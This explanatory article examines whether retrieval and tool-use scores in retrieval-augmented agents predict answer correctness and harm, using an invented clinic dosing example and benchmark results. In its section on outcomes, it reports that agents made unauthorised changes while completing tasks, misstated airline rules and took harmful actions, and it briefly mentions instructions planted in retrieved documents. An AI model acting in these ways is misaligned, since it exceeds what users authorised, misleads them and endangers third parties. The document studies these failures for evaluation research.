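# When component scores in retrieval-augmented agents fail to predict safety

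## How a retrieval-augmented agent works and what its component scores measure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question and placed in its prompt. Researchers at Meta AI introduced it in 2020, combining a retriever, which searches a collection of text, with a generator, which writes the answer. The knowledge stored in a model's weights during training becomes outdated and has gaps on specialist subjects, and a document collection is easier to keep current. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) reviewed 128 of the most cited RAG studies and classed 8.59% of them as medical.

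An agent is a language model that completes a task by choosing and carrying out steps, including calls to tools. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent takes in an observation, fetches relevant memory, proposes an action, checks it against rules, executes it, and starts again from whatever has changed. A retrieval-augmented agent is an agent with a tool that searches documents. It can cause harm beyond giving wrong information, because some of its actions, such as payments and deletions, are hard to undo.

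Engineers usually test each part of a retrieval-augmented agent separately and give it a component score, such as the share of relevant documents that the search finds. The people who use the agent or are affected by it care about the downstream outcome, which is what the whole system says or does, judged for correctness, task success or harm. Testing whether component scores predict downstream outcomes, especially harm, requires exact definitions of both.

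### An imagined clinic assistant

In this example, a fictional outpatient clinic with invented guidance and numbers uses an assistant of this kind. Its four tools let it search the clinic's dosing guidance, read a patient's record, submit a medication order to the pharmacy, and send a question back to the clinician. Xu describes most healthcare agents as more limited, with read-only access and a clinician who confirms each proposed action. The assistant in this example submits orders on its own, so an error anywhere in the pipeline can reach a patient.

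A doctor asks the assistant to look up the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with a clot in the leg and to place the order. The patient's record lists poor kidney function, and the clinic's guidance is to halve the dose for such patients.

### From the request to the order

The assistant first turns the request into a search query, and a poor query can be enough to make the answer wrong. For example, a query that names the drug and the clot but omits the patient's kidney function will mostly return the standard dose. Teams tend to score the query by the search results it produces, which is only a proxy for the quality of the answer. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026) found that the wording with the best ranking score often differs from the wording that leads to the best answer.

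Before any requests arrive, engineers split the guidance into passages and run each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a request arrives, the system embeds the query the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the system then returns the $k$ passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

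Older keyword search is still better at matching exact strings such as product codes and rare names, which in a clinic would include many drug names. Some systems therefore merge the rankings from both methods.

Now the scores. Let $R_k$ be the set of the top $k$ passages, and $G$ the set of all passages in the collection that are relevant to the query. Someone has to decide what counts as relevant, either a human annotator or a judge model, meaning a language model that does the labelling in a human's place. Then

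$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{|R_k \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision@}k = \frac{|R_k \cap G|}{k}.$$

Recall is the share of the relevant passages that the retriever found, and precision is the share of what it returned that is relevant. Neither depends on the order within the top $k$. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does. With $\text{rel}_i = 1$ if the passage at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 if not,

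$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k},$$

where IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) uses recall and nDCG in this yes-or-no form. Usage varies, though. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) describes recall@k as whether relevant evidence appears among the top results at all, which is a much easier test to pass when a question needs several passages.

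Suppose the clinic's collection holds three relevant passages: the standard dose table, the timing of the first dose, and the reduction for poor kidney function. The search returns this list:

| Rank $i$ | Passage | Relevant? | $1/\log_2(i+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of clot treatment | no | 1.000 |
| 2 | Standard dose table | yes | 0.631 |
| 3 | Dose for preventing clots after surgery | no | 0.500 |
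| 4 | Timing of the first dose | yes | 0.431 |
| 5 | How to store the syringes | no | 0.387 |

Recall@5 is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision@5 is 2/5, or 0.40. The DCG is 0.631 + 0.431 = 1.062. An ideal list would rank all three relevant passages first, giving an IDCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, so nDCG@5 is 0.50. The passage at rank 3 is a distractor, meaning that it is on the topic of the question but lacks the answer and can mislead the model. None of the formulas penalises it more than the note about storing syringes.

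The passage that the search missed is the kidney reduction. If it had found that one at rank 4 and missed the timing of the first dose instead, all three scores would be exactly the same. (Weighting such errors by their severity is one way to break the tie.)

A second model, called a reranker, then reorders the retriever's results. If it moves the two relevant passages to ranks 1 and 2, nDCG@5 rises to 1.631/2.131, or 0.77, while recall@5 and precision@5 don't change. A reranker can't add passages that the retriever didn't return.

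The system then packs passages into the prompt. If only three fit, reranking changes which passages the model receives, and the top three now include two relevant passages instead of one. Roitman gives a typical template that numbers each passage, lists its source and page, and includes an instruction to answer only from the passages or say that they are insufficient. Context precision measures the share of the packed text that is relevant, and context recall measures whether that text contains everything the answer needs.

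Judge models now compute many of these scores. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored context precision, context recall, faithfulness and answer relevancy on 250 samples. It had also written the answers, and the study lists this circularity as a limitation. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) excluded context recall from its analyses because the scores from its GPT-5.1 judge were systematically unreliable.

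With the passages in place, the model writes its answer. The usual score here is faithfulness, also called groundedness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of claims in the answer that the retrieved passages support}}{\text{number of claims in the answer}}$$

To compute faithfulness, a human or a judge model breaks the answer into separate claims and checks each against the retrieved passages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that teams often use entailment models for this check, which are trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The score measures only whether the passages support the answer, and the passages themselves may be false or incomplete. A correct answer can therefore be unfaithful, as when a model supplies from memory a fact that the passages lack, and a faithful answer can be wrong. In the clinic, an answer that copies the standard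 dose and the timing of the first dose scores 1.0, even though that dose is twice the right amount for the patient.

Last, the assistant acts. It has to pick a tool and fill in the tool's arguments. Xu defines tool-selection accuracy over steps, pooled across all the tasks in a test:

$$\text{tool-selection accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of steps where the agent chose the correct tool}}{\text{number of steps in all tasks together}}$$

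Other papers count tool selection differently. *JTPRO* (2026) counts per query and gives credit for calling no tool when none is needed. *AppSelectBench* (2025) accepts any tool from a list of valid ones, since several applications can often do the same job. For arguments, *JTPRO* reports slot-filling accuracy, the share of the correct argument values that the agent supplied, counted only where it picked the right tool. An order for the blood thinner has four slots: patient, drug, dose and frequency. If the assistant chooses the right tool and gets every slot right except the dose, its tool-selection accuracy is 1 and its slot-filling accuracy is 0.75.

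Any per-step score also depends on whether the agent works from a correct history or from its own. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured both on chains of dependent tool calls. On chains of six, a small Llama model made 57% of calls correctly when given a correct history, and 18% when it had to build on its own earlier calls. Part of that drop comes from the scoring. After one mistake, the model could no longer know the values in the answer key, so every later call was marked wrong even if it was sensible. When Noorain and colleagues instead gave credit for continuing correctly from the value the model actually held, the earlier mistake lowered its accuracy by only about 15%.

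### Three outcomes and two kinds of harm

A correct answer, a completed task and the absence of harm are separate outcomes at the end of the pipeline, though people often treat them as one. An answer is correct if it is true, here that this patient needs half the standard dose. A task is complete when the required change has been made, here when an order for that dose is waiting at the pharmacy. Harm is absent if nothing the system said or did along the way left anyone worse off. If the assistant states the right dose but never submits the order, it has answered correctly without completing the task. If it submits the right order but also cancels another prescription that looked like a duplicate, it has answered correctly and completed the task, but the patient may be in danger. If it is unsure and sends the doctor a question, the task is unfinished but no one is hurt, provided the delay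 is short.

Benchmarks that score these outcomes separately find that agents can do well on one and badly on the other. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and compared every change an agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. Agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure somewhat overstates the gap between the outcomes because it includes deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask the user and there is no goal to miss. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, it was 4.1%. The differences between models are stronger evidence. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often (87.6% and 88.1%) but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs, respectively. Unauthorised changes are only a proxy for harm, since the benchmark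 does not measure how bad the consequences would be.

Agents also often respect prohibitions without completing the task. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials where the task included at least one, but met the full requirements in only 66.8%. An agent that does very little would score well on safety alone. Agents can also make false statements while completing a task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline-service runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks but a judge model flagged a violation. The violation was real in 30 of them, and the errors included misstated cancellation rules.

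Harm comes in two kinds. In one, a well-meaning user, like the doctor with the blood thinner, gets wrong content or a wrong action based on it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark made up entirely of cases where ordinary instructions can lead to harm to innocent parties. In one task, an assistant books a spa session. One screen gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Open-weight and flagship general-purpose agents took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The proprietary models stayed at or below 3.6%, though for three of the five configurations this was partly because they left harmless work unfinished.

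In the other kind, the user wants something harmful and the system helps. Someone might ask the clinic assistant which dose of the blood thinner would kill a relative without raising suspicion. Researchers measure this by how often the system refuses. AgentHarm, a benchmark that *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses, pairs 176 harmful requests with 176 benign ones on similar tasks, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything. Instructions that an attacker has planted in a retrieved document fall somewhere between the two kinds, because the attacker intends harm but the user doesn't.

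The distinction matters because higher component scores should mean a safer answer for the doctor but a more dangerous one for the poisoner. Higher recall and faithfulness should make the dose more accurate in both cases. A retriever that finds every relevant passage on lethal doses gets a perfect recall score regardless of who asked.

### Why teams score the parts anyway

The most obvious reason to use component scores is that they take less time and money to produce than tests of whole agents. Once a collection has relevance labels, computing recall for a new retriever requires only running searches and counting results, without generating answers or simulating actions. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues ran 17 model configurations through multi-step tasks in virtual machines, and the model calls cost about 20,000 US dollars. Human judgement is slower still. Roitman estimates that expert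 evaluation takes weeks and live trials with users take months, and recommends cheap measures for rapid iteration and expensive ones for final validation.

Component scores also help locate the cause of a failure. When the clinic's assistant orders the wrong dose, the order alone does not reveal whether the search missed a passage or the model ignored it. *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and scoring RAG systems, reports context scores alongside faithfulness to help distinguish these two failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* also offers rules of thumb for choosing a fix, such as improving reranking when recall is high but faithfulness is low. But if a model has the right passage and still invents a claim, the fix could just as well be a better prompt or a different model.

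Using component scores to judge a whole system assumes that raising one part's score, with the rest of the pipeline held fixed, will improve the final outcome or at least not worsen it. For safety, this means that harm should fall as the score rises. The assumption has some support when the outcome is answer quality. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) found that retrieval scores based on individual facts predict the quality of what a RAG system writes reliably enough to replace some of the expensive testing. It also found that the link can weaken in more complex or iterative pipelines. An agent that searches, reads, searches again and then places an order is one such pipeline.

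## Testing whether retrieval scores predict answers

To test whether a retrieval score predicts the whole system's behavior, an evaluator changes only the retriever and keeps the language model, prompt, questions and method of judging answers the same. The evaluator records the retrieval score and the final outcome for each retriever and question, then calculates how strongly the two are correlated.

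*BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares two agents that differed only in their search tools and the instructions for using them. One browsed a tree of raw files, and the other searched the same collection with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the keywords they share with the query. Both used the same model, questions and judge, and both could make up to 80 tool calls. On the full collection, the BM25 agent beat the file browser by 32.5 points, scoring 69.4. The file browser's weakness was finding documents. It reached at least one key document on only 39.0% of questions, but it scored 85.9 on those questions. The result also depended on the size of the collection. On a smaller version, the file browser did about as well as a simple BM25 pipeline without an agent, but it trailed that pipeline by 18 points on the full collection.

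Two extra runs make the results easier to interpret. One gives the model no documents, which shows how many questions it can answer without retrieval. The other uses oracle context, where the model always receives the documents that contain the answer. If a model gets 80% of questions right with no documents and 85% with oracle context, the choice of retriever can make little difference to accuracy.

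Agents write their own queries and change them after seeing results, so it helps to compute two retrieval scores. A standalone score comes from running the same fixed queries through each retriever. A run-level score covers everything the agent retrieved during the task, so it depends on the agent's queries as well as the retriever.

### Correlation across systems and across questions

The simplest rank correlation is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of retrievers and asks whether the one with the higher retrieval score also has the better outcome. With $n$ retrievers, $C$ pairs that agree and $D$ pairs that disagree,

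$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Suppose the clinic tries four retrievers with recall of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the assistant then answers 61%, 66%, 64% and 72% of questions correctly. Recall and accuracy rank five of the six pairs of retrievers in the same order and one in the opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, another rank correlation, replaces each value with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match. Here it is 0.80. For both measures, 1 means identical orderings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite orderings.

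Pearson's correlation, $r$, uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. *Beyond Relevance* uses it to test whether better retrieval brings better reports, because rankings discard the size of each improvement. However, a single outlier can shift $r$ a lot, while shifting a rank correlation only a little. One of the paper's experiments has such an outlier: 14 of 15 retrieval set-ups led to reports covering between 51% and 62% of the required facts, and the other led to 26%.

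Evaluators can correlate retrieval scores with answer scores using either system averages or results on individual questions, and the two correlations often differ. In *Beyond Relevance*, one pipeline wrote reports from news articles using each of the 15 retrieval set-ups. The correlation between nDCG and coverage of the required facts was 0.85 for averages across set-ups, but 0.14 across individual topics.

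Both can be true because averaging removes noise. Imagine that an extra 0.1 of recall raises the chance of a correct answer by 3 percentage points. Recall on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the retrievers' average recall has a standard deviation of 0.1. Everything else that affects an answer, such as how the model happens to read a passage, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. On single questions, the correlation is

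$$r_{\text{questions}} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{(0.3 \times 0.3)^2 + 0.45^2}} \approx 0.20.$$

Averaging over 400 questions divides the noise by $\sqrt{400} = 20$, if it is independent from one question to the next. Across retrievers, the correlation is then

$$r_{\text{systems}} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{(0.3 \times 0.1)^2 + (0.45/20)^2}} = 0.80.$$

Recall has the same effect on answers in both calculations.

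A high correlation between retrieval scores and answer quality across systems helps a team choose a retriever, but it is weak evidence that any one answer is right. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) tested three retrievers on 3,610 questions and found clear differences in average answer quality (0.33, 0.40 and 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1). The study also used estimates of the retrieved passages' relevance to predict the quality of individual answers, and the best estimate reached a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with two passages in the prompt. Similarly, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of code search, found that embedding search was better on average, but keyword search beat it on 24% of queries in one test set and 21% in another. None of the classifiers or judge models that the study tried could identify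 those queries.

The correlation across questions often matters more for safety, because the clinic's patient gets one order, and the retriever's average score over 400 other patients doesn't make that order safe.

### Pitfalls

Pooling questions can make retrieval scores correlate with correct answers even when retrieval has no effect. Easy questions tend to have documents that are easy to find and answers that are easy to work out, so recall and correctness rise together even if the model ignores what it retrieves. Comparing retrievers on the same question avoids this problem, for example by subtracting each question's average recall and average correctness before correlating the two. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) did this and also tested its predictions on held-out topics. It used a version of nDCG that gives credit only for passages that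 support the answer. This score brought the ranking of systems closer to the ranking by final results, but it improved the choice of system for only one of two answer-generation methods and did not reliably predict answer quality on the held-out topics.

Many studies also compare too few systems. With 15 systems, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.93, and one of 0.29 has an interval of −0.26 to 0.70. The real uncertainty is larger when retrieval set-ups share an embedding model or a reranker, because these intervals assume independent systems.

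Too few questions cause the same problem. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested an agentic search method on 51 questions, and it beat BM25 by 7.8 percentage points, or four questions. The two methods differed on 22 questions, of which the new one won 13 and BM25 won 9. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. *Beyond Top-K* concludes that its evidence does not establish a difference between the two methods. The evidence does establish a difference between the new method and embedding search, which trailed it by 43.1 points, though the paper notes that better settings would have raised embedding search well above that result.

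A high correlation with answer quality can mean that a retrieval score measures something besides retrieval. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of answers. One retrieval score, claim recall, had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with the ratings. Some retrieval scores correlated more strongly with the ratings than with recall itself, and according to the study, measuring retrieval alone is unlikely to explain this. For example, a score that a judge model computes from a reference answer may reflect how hard the question is.

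### Where retrieval scores predicted little

Salemi and Zamani reported an influential early result in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024). They retrieved 50 Wikipedia passages per question, gave them to a small language model, and checked how well different relevance labels predicted the outcome on each question. The human labels came from an existing benchmark that records which articles support each answer. The table shows Kendall's tau between nDCG and the outcome with BM25 as the retriever.

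| Source of relevance labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Judge model (Mistral 7B) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Passage contains the answer | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.37 | n/a |
| eRAG | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The first three datasets contain factual questions, and FEVER contains claims to verify, so its answers ("supported" or "refuted") don't appear in the passages.

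The last row is the remedy that Salemi and Zamani proposed. Their method, eRAG, runs the system's own language model on each retrieved document by itself and uses the quality of the resulting answer as that document's label:

$$G_q(d) = E\big(M(q, \{d\}),\, y\big).$$

Here $M(q, \{d\})$ is the model's answer to question $q$ when document $d$ is the only one in the prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, and $E$ is the task's measure, such as exact match. If 10 of the 50 documents each lead the model to the correct answer on their own, precision is 0.2. The same labels can be used to compute nDCG. Processing 50 short prompts takes less computation than processing one long prompt, and eRAG ran about 2.5 times as fast as full tests on average.

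Because eRAG's labels come from running the generator on each document and checking its output against known answers, eRAG is closer to a low-compute test of the whole system than to a separate measure of retrieval. It can also undervalue documents that help only in combination. In the clinic, neither the standard dose table nor the kidney reduction is enough on its own to give the right dose, so eRAG would label both passages useless. Even so, eRAG's correlation was highest on HotpotQA, where many questions need facts from two articles. Across the datasets that Salemi and Zamani checked, though, the correlation fell as the number of documents grew, which they attribute to scoring documents separately when the model uses them together.

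The low figures for human labels also need some discounting, because the labels applied to whole articles. Salemi and Zamani counted every 100-word passage of a supporting article as relevant, including passages that had nothing to do with the question. The main experiments also used a model with 60 million parameters, far smaller than those in use today. The study is good evidence that coarse relevance labels can fail, but we can infer little from it about how a current model responds to better retrieval.

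A newer result looks even worse for recall as a predictor of answers. Large systems usually use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is much faster than comparing a query with every vector in the collection but misses some of the closest matches. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, tested whether these misses affect answers. For each question, they took the 10 passages closest to the query and replaced some of them with the next closest, lowering recall in steps from 1.0 to 0.4. At 0.4, the prompt held four of the original ten passages and the six ranked just below those ten. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the questions.

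Answer quality barely changed on HotpotQA, MS MARCO and PubMedQA, three datasets with human-written answers. A judge model's grades moved by less than 1%, and on PubMedQA they stayed between 8.66 and 8.73 out of 10. One measure of similarity to the human answers varied by up to 5.1% but did not decline steadily.

In this experiment, however, recall means overlap with the passages whose vectors are closest to the query, whether or not those passages are relevant. The replacements were nearly as close as the originals. The collections were small (between about 3,400 and 79,000 passages) and consisted of candidate passages that the datasets had already gathered for each question. The experiment shows that swapping one near match for another is usually harmless on average, but not what happens when the only passage with a crucial fact is missing. Averages could also hide such cases. Dimitropoulos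 and Mamoulis cite work by Wang and colleagues in which systems with similar average recall produced noticeably different answers because some did very badly on a minority of hard queries.

Changing the search tool also makes little difference to some agents' results. *Embeddings vs. Grep* gave a coding agent four ways to search a code base, from simple text matching to embeddings, and measured how often it edited exactly the right set of files. Over 96 tasks, that share varied by only about 0.04 across the four methods. On 30 of those tasks, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across four set-ups built on three language models. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of an assistant for midwives, a new embedding model raised retrieval precision from 0.270 to 0.396, but the share of key facts that appeared in the answers stayed flat.

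### Where retrieval scores predicted a lot

Questions that models can't answer without searching give the opposite result. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 830 such questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Each question gives several obscure clues to its answer, and human annotators checked which documents support those clues, an average of 6.1 documents per question. Because the collection is fixed, researchers can change the retriever and nothing else. The table compares BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong embedding model. It reports run-level recall, the share of the supporting documents that the agent found across all its searches.

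| Agent's model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Recall, BM25 | Recall, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% |

Accuracy rose for every model. With oracle context, GPT-4.1 reached 93.5%, so most of its errors with either retriever came from failing to retrieve the needed documents.

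The standalone scores predicted the direction of the change but greatly overstated its size. When the full question served as the query, Recall@5 was 1.2% for BM25 and 14.5% for the embedding model, a twelvefold difference. GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question with either retriever and narrowed the gap to 61.7% versus 79.0%. Similarly, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) found that on other benchmarks, letting an agent direct the search shrank the gap in retrieval scores between weaker and stronger embedding models by 57% on average.

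The BrowseComp-Plus team provided a second test by adding millions of web pages to the collection. The embedding model's Recall@5 fell to 11.6%, while BM25's rose to 2.2%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy moved the same way, falling from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding model and rising from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25.

In *AgentIR*, a later study with more retrievers, an overlapping team (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran eight retrieval set-ups with each of four agent configurations on the same benchmark. In three of the four configurations, ranking the set-ups by run-level recall gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a Kendall's tau of 1). In the fourth, 2 of the 28 pairs of set-ups are ranked differently. However, recall did not determine how much accuracy differed between set-ups. With the agent Tongyi DeepResearch, BM25 and a retriever called Agentic-R had almost the same recall (46.8%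 and 47.7%), but their accuracy was 34.0% and 44.7%.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), Liu, Zhu and their co-authors gave six agents the same retriever and the BrowseComp-Plus questions, and analysed 4,919 runs. Average accuracy and run-level recall had a correlation of 0.99, but that rests on six points, and comparing agents on the same question gives stronger evidence. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer and others didn't. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

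Finding the document was therefore almost necessary for a correct answer, but it wasn't enough. Liu and Zhu call a wrong answer a retrieval gap if the agent never found such a document and a utilization gap if it did. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of errors for five agents and 48.0% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly as accurate as Kimi K2.6 (68.6% against 69.2%), but most of its errors were retrieval gaps while most of Kimi's were utilization gaps, so the two would benefit from different fixes.

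All six agents in the study used the same retriever, so its standalone recall cannot explain why their accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 74.1%. Their search results differed because they wrote different queries. The comparison also cannot fully separate good searching from prior knowledge, since an agent that already suspects the answer knows what to search for.

*Beyond Relevance* offers the most careful test of which retrieval score to use. Its reports have to include a list of separate facts, and the outcome is the share of those facts that a report states with a suitable citation. Its best predictor was α-nDCG, which rewards a ranking for covering different facts. The document at rank $i$ earns

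$$g_i = \sum_{f} J(d_i, f)\,(1-\alpha)^{c_{f,i-1}},$$

where $J(d_i, f)$ is 1 if the document contains fact $f$ and 0 if not, and $c_{f,i-1}$ is the number of higher-ranked documents that already contain it. The rest of the calculation is the same as for nDCG. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a second passage repeating the clinic's standard dose earns half as much as the first, while the first passage to mention the kidney reduction earns full credit.

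The following correlations come from a benchmark of 19 complex report requests. The pipelines range from one that searches once to one that repeatedly looks for gaps in its information and searches again.

| Pipeline | α-nDCG, across systems | α-nDCG, across topics | Relevance nDCG, across topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Three queries | 0.49 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Ten queries | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
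| Iterative search | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.02 |

Coverage predicted report quality far better than relevance did. Across systems, the link weakened from 0.81 to 0.29 as the pipelines did more of their own searching, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the decline is uncertain. In the iterative pipeline, plain BM25 and a combination of three retrievers with a reranker both led to 49% coverage, although the combination's α-nDCG was nearly twice as high. Iterating did not improve the reports either, as the ten-query pipeline had higher coverage than the iterative one with every retrieval set-up.

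### What separates the cases

What the model already knows explains much of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues define the utility of a set of retrieved documents as the quality of the answer with them minus the quality without them:

$$U = P(\text{answer with documents}) - P(\text{answer without documents}).$$

A relevant document can make a model's answer worse. When asked who has won the most NBA MVP awards, a model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar from memory. It answered incorrectly after receiving a relevant passage that described a player's record six awards without naming him. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) measured the gain from retrieval on three datasets in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*. The average gain was positive, but gains clustered near zero, and more than 30% of HotpotQA questions had a negative gain. A retrieval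 score can't predict answers well when so many of them hardly depend on retrieval, but almost all answers on BrowseComp-Plus do depend on it.

A model's prior knowledge can even reverse the correlation. In a test of articles written from videos, *Beyond Relevance* found that better retrieval correlated with more accurate articles (0.65) but lower coverage of the required facts (−0.68). The videos showed major events from 2015 to 2023, which the model had probably learned about in training. The negative correlation is uncertain because the test compared only 10 retrieval set-ups and coverage varied by only about four percentage points. For the clinic, the comparison suggests that recall should predict answers better for local guidance that no model has seen than for textbook pharmacology.

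How well retrieval scores predict answers also depends on how many documents an answer needs. In the news-report benchmark, where each request needs many facts, ordinary relevance scores barely predicted results on single topics. In a second benchmark with short questions, which one good document can often answer, their correlation with results was between 0.29 and 0.35, not far below the 0.32 to 0.44 for α-nDCG. A retriever can earn a high relevance score by returning ten documents that say the same thing, which is enough for a simple question but leaves out most of what a complex report needs.

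Redundancy in the collection, by contrast, makes a missed passage matter less. If five passages contain the answer, missing one lowers recall but doesn't change the answer, which probably helps explain why Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis saw so little damage. Missing the only passage that contains it can make the answer wrong. The clinic's collection could easily include both cases, with the standard dose repeated in a dozen protocols and the kidney-related dose reduction in only one. Recall would then be an excellent predictor of the few answers that depend on the kidney passage, but would predict most of the others poorly.

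A score also predicts better when it measures what the task requires. In *Beyond Relevance*, the correlation for the iterative pipeline dropped to 0.09 when the retrieval score came from a different benchmark and measured relevance instead of coverage, but the correlation for the single-query pipeline was 0.90. Ordinary scores also don't account for the damage distractors do or measure what reaches the prompt. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) found that whether the answer remains in the text the model reads predicts quality better than recall does.

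### Correctness as a stand-in for harm

All of these studies measure how correct or complete the output is, and none measures harm. One BrowseComp-Plus question leads to the state bird of Idaho, and an agent that named a Himalayan pheasant instead harmed nobody. Because the studies give every wrong answer the same weight, two retrievers can look equally good when one is much more dangerous. Suppose the clinic's assistant answers 93 of 100 dosing questions correctly with one retriever and 90 with another. If the first retriever's seven errors are all double doses for kidney patients and the second's ten are about how to store syringes, the first is more dangerous despite its higher accuracy.

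The procedure would also work for measuring harm, but it would need many more questions because serious harm is usually rarer than error. On 830 questions, the rise in GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% amounts to about 118 more correct answers, far too many to be chance. If 2% of runs with one retriever caused harm, about 17 runs would be harmful. A retriever that halved the risk would produce about 8, and if the runs are independent, chance alone would create a gap at least that large roughly one time in ten. An evaluator could add questions on which harm is likely, such as drug doses for patients with failing kidneys, but the harm rate would then no longer describe ordinary use.

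## Scoring what the model reads after reranking and packing

The retrieval scores in the previous section describe the list that a search returns, but the language model reads only what reaches its prompt. A reranker may first reorder the list, and the system then packs the top passages into the prompt's limited space. A good list can still produce a bad prompt if distractors appear beside the right passage, if the right passage is placed where the model tends to overlook it, or if packing cuts the answer.

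### Distractors

Standard ranking scores treat all irrelevant passages alike. To test whether that is safe, *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gave six open-weight models factual questions with five passages each, only one of which contained the answer. The remaining four were weak distractors in one condition and strong distractors in the other.

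The study measures a distractor's strength by showing the model the question with that passage alone and telling it to decline if the passage lacks the answer. The strength is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{no response} \mid q, p).$$

Replacing weak distractors (below 0.2) with strong ones (above 0.8) lowered accuracy for all six models, by 5.1 to 9.1 percentage points. Even the largest, Llama 70B, dropped from 90.3% to 83.5%. The passage lists with weak and strong distractors have the same recall and the same precision@5 of 0.2, and they also have the same nDCG if the relevant passage has the same rank in each.

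A better retriever can make the problem worse. Trappolini and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues in which irrelevant passages from strong retrievers misled models more than those from weak retrievers. In the clinic, a weak search might return a parking note alongside the dosing guidance, while a strong one might return the same drug's dose for preventing clots after surgery.

More distractors also mean a longer prompt, and length alone could confuse a model. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. Given only the passage with the answer, a small model called Phi-2 matched the answer key exactly on 52.5% of questions. Adding 19 strong distractors lowered this to 24.5%, and swapping 15 of them for weakly related passages of the same length raised it to 30.5%. Distractor strength therefore matters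 even at a fixed length, but the swap recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The remaining four strong distractors and the longer prompt may account for the rest. Results also depended on passage length. For a second small model, the swap gained 4.5 points with 50-word passages and nothing with 80-word ones.

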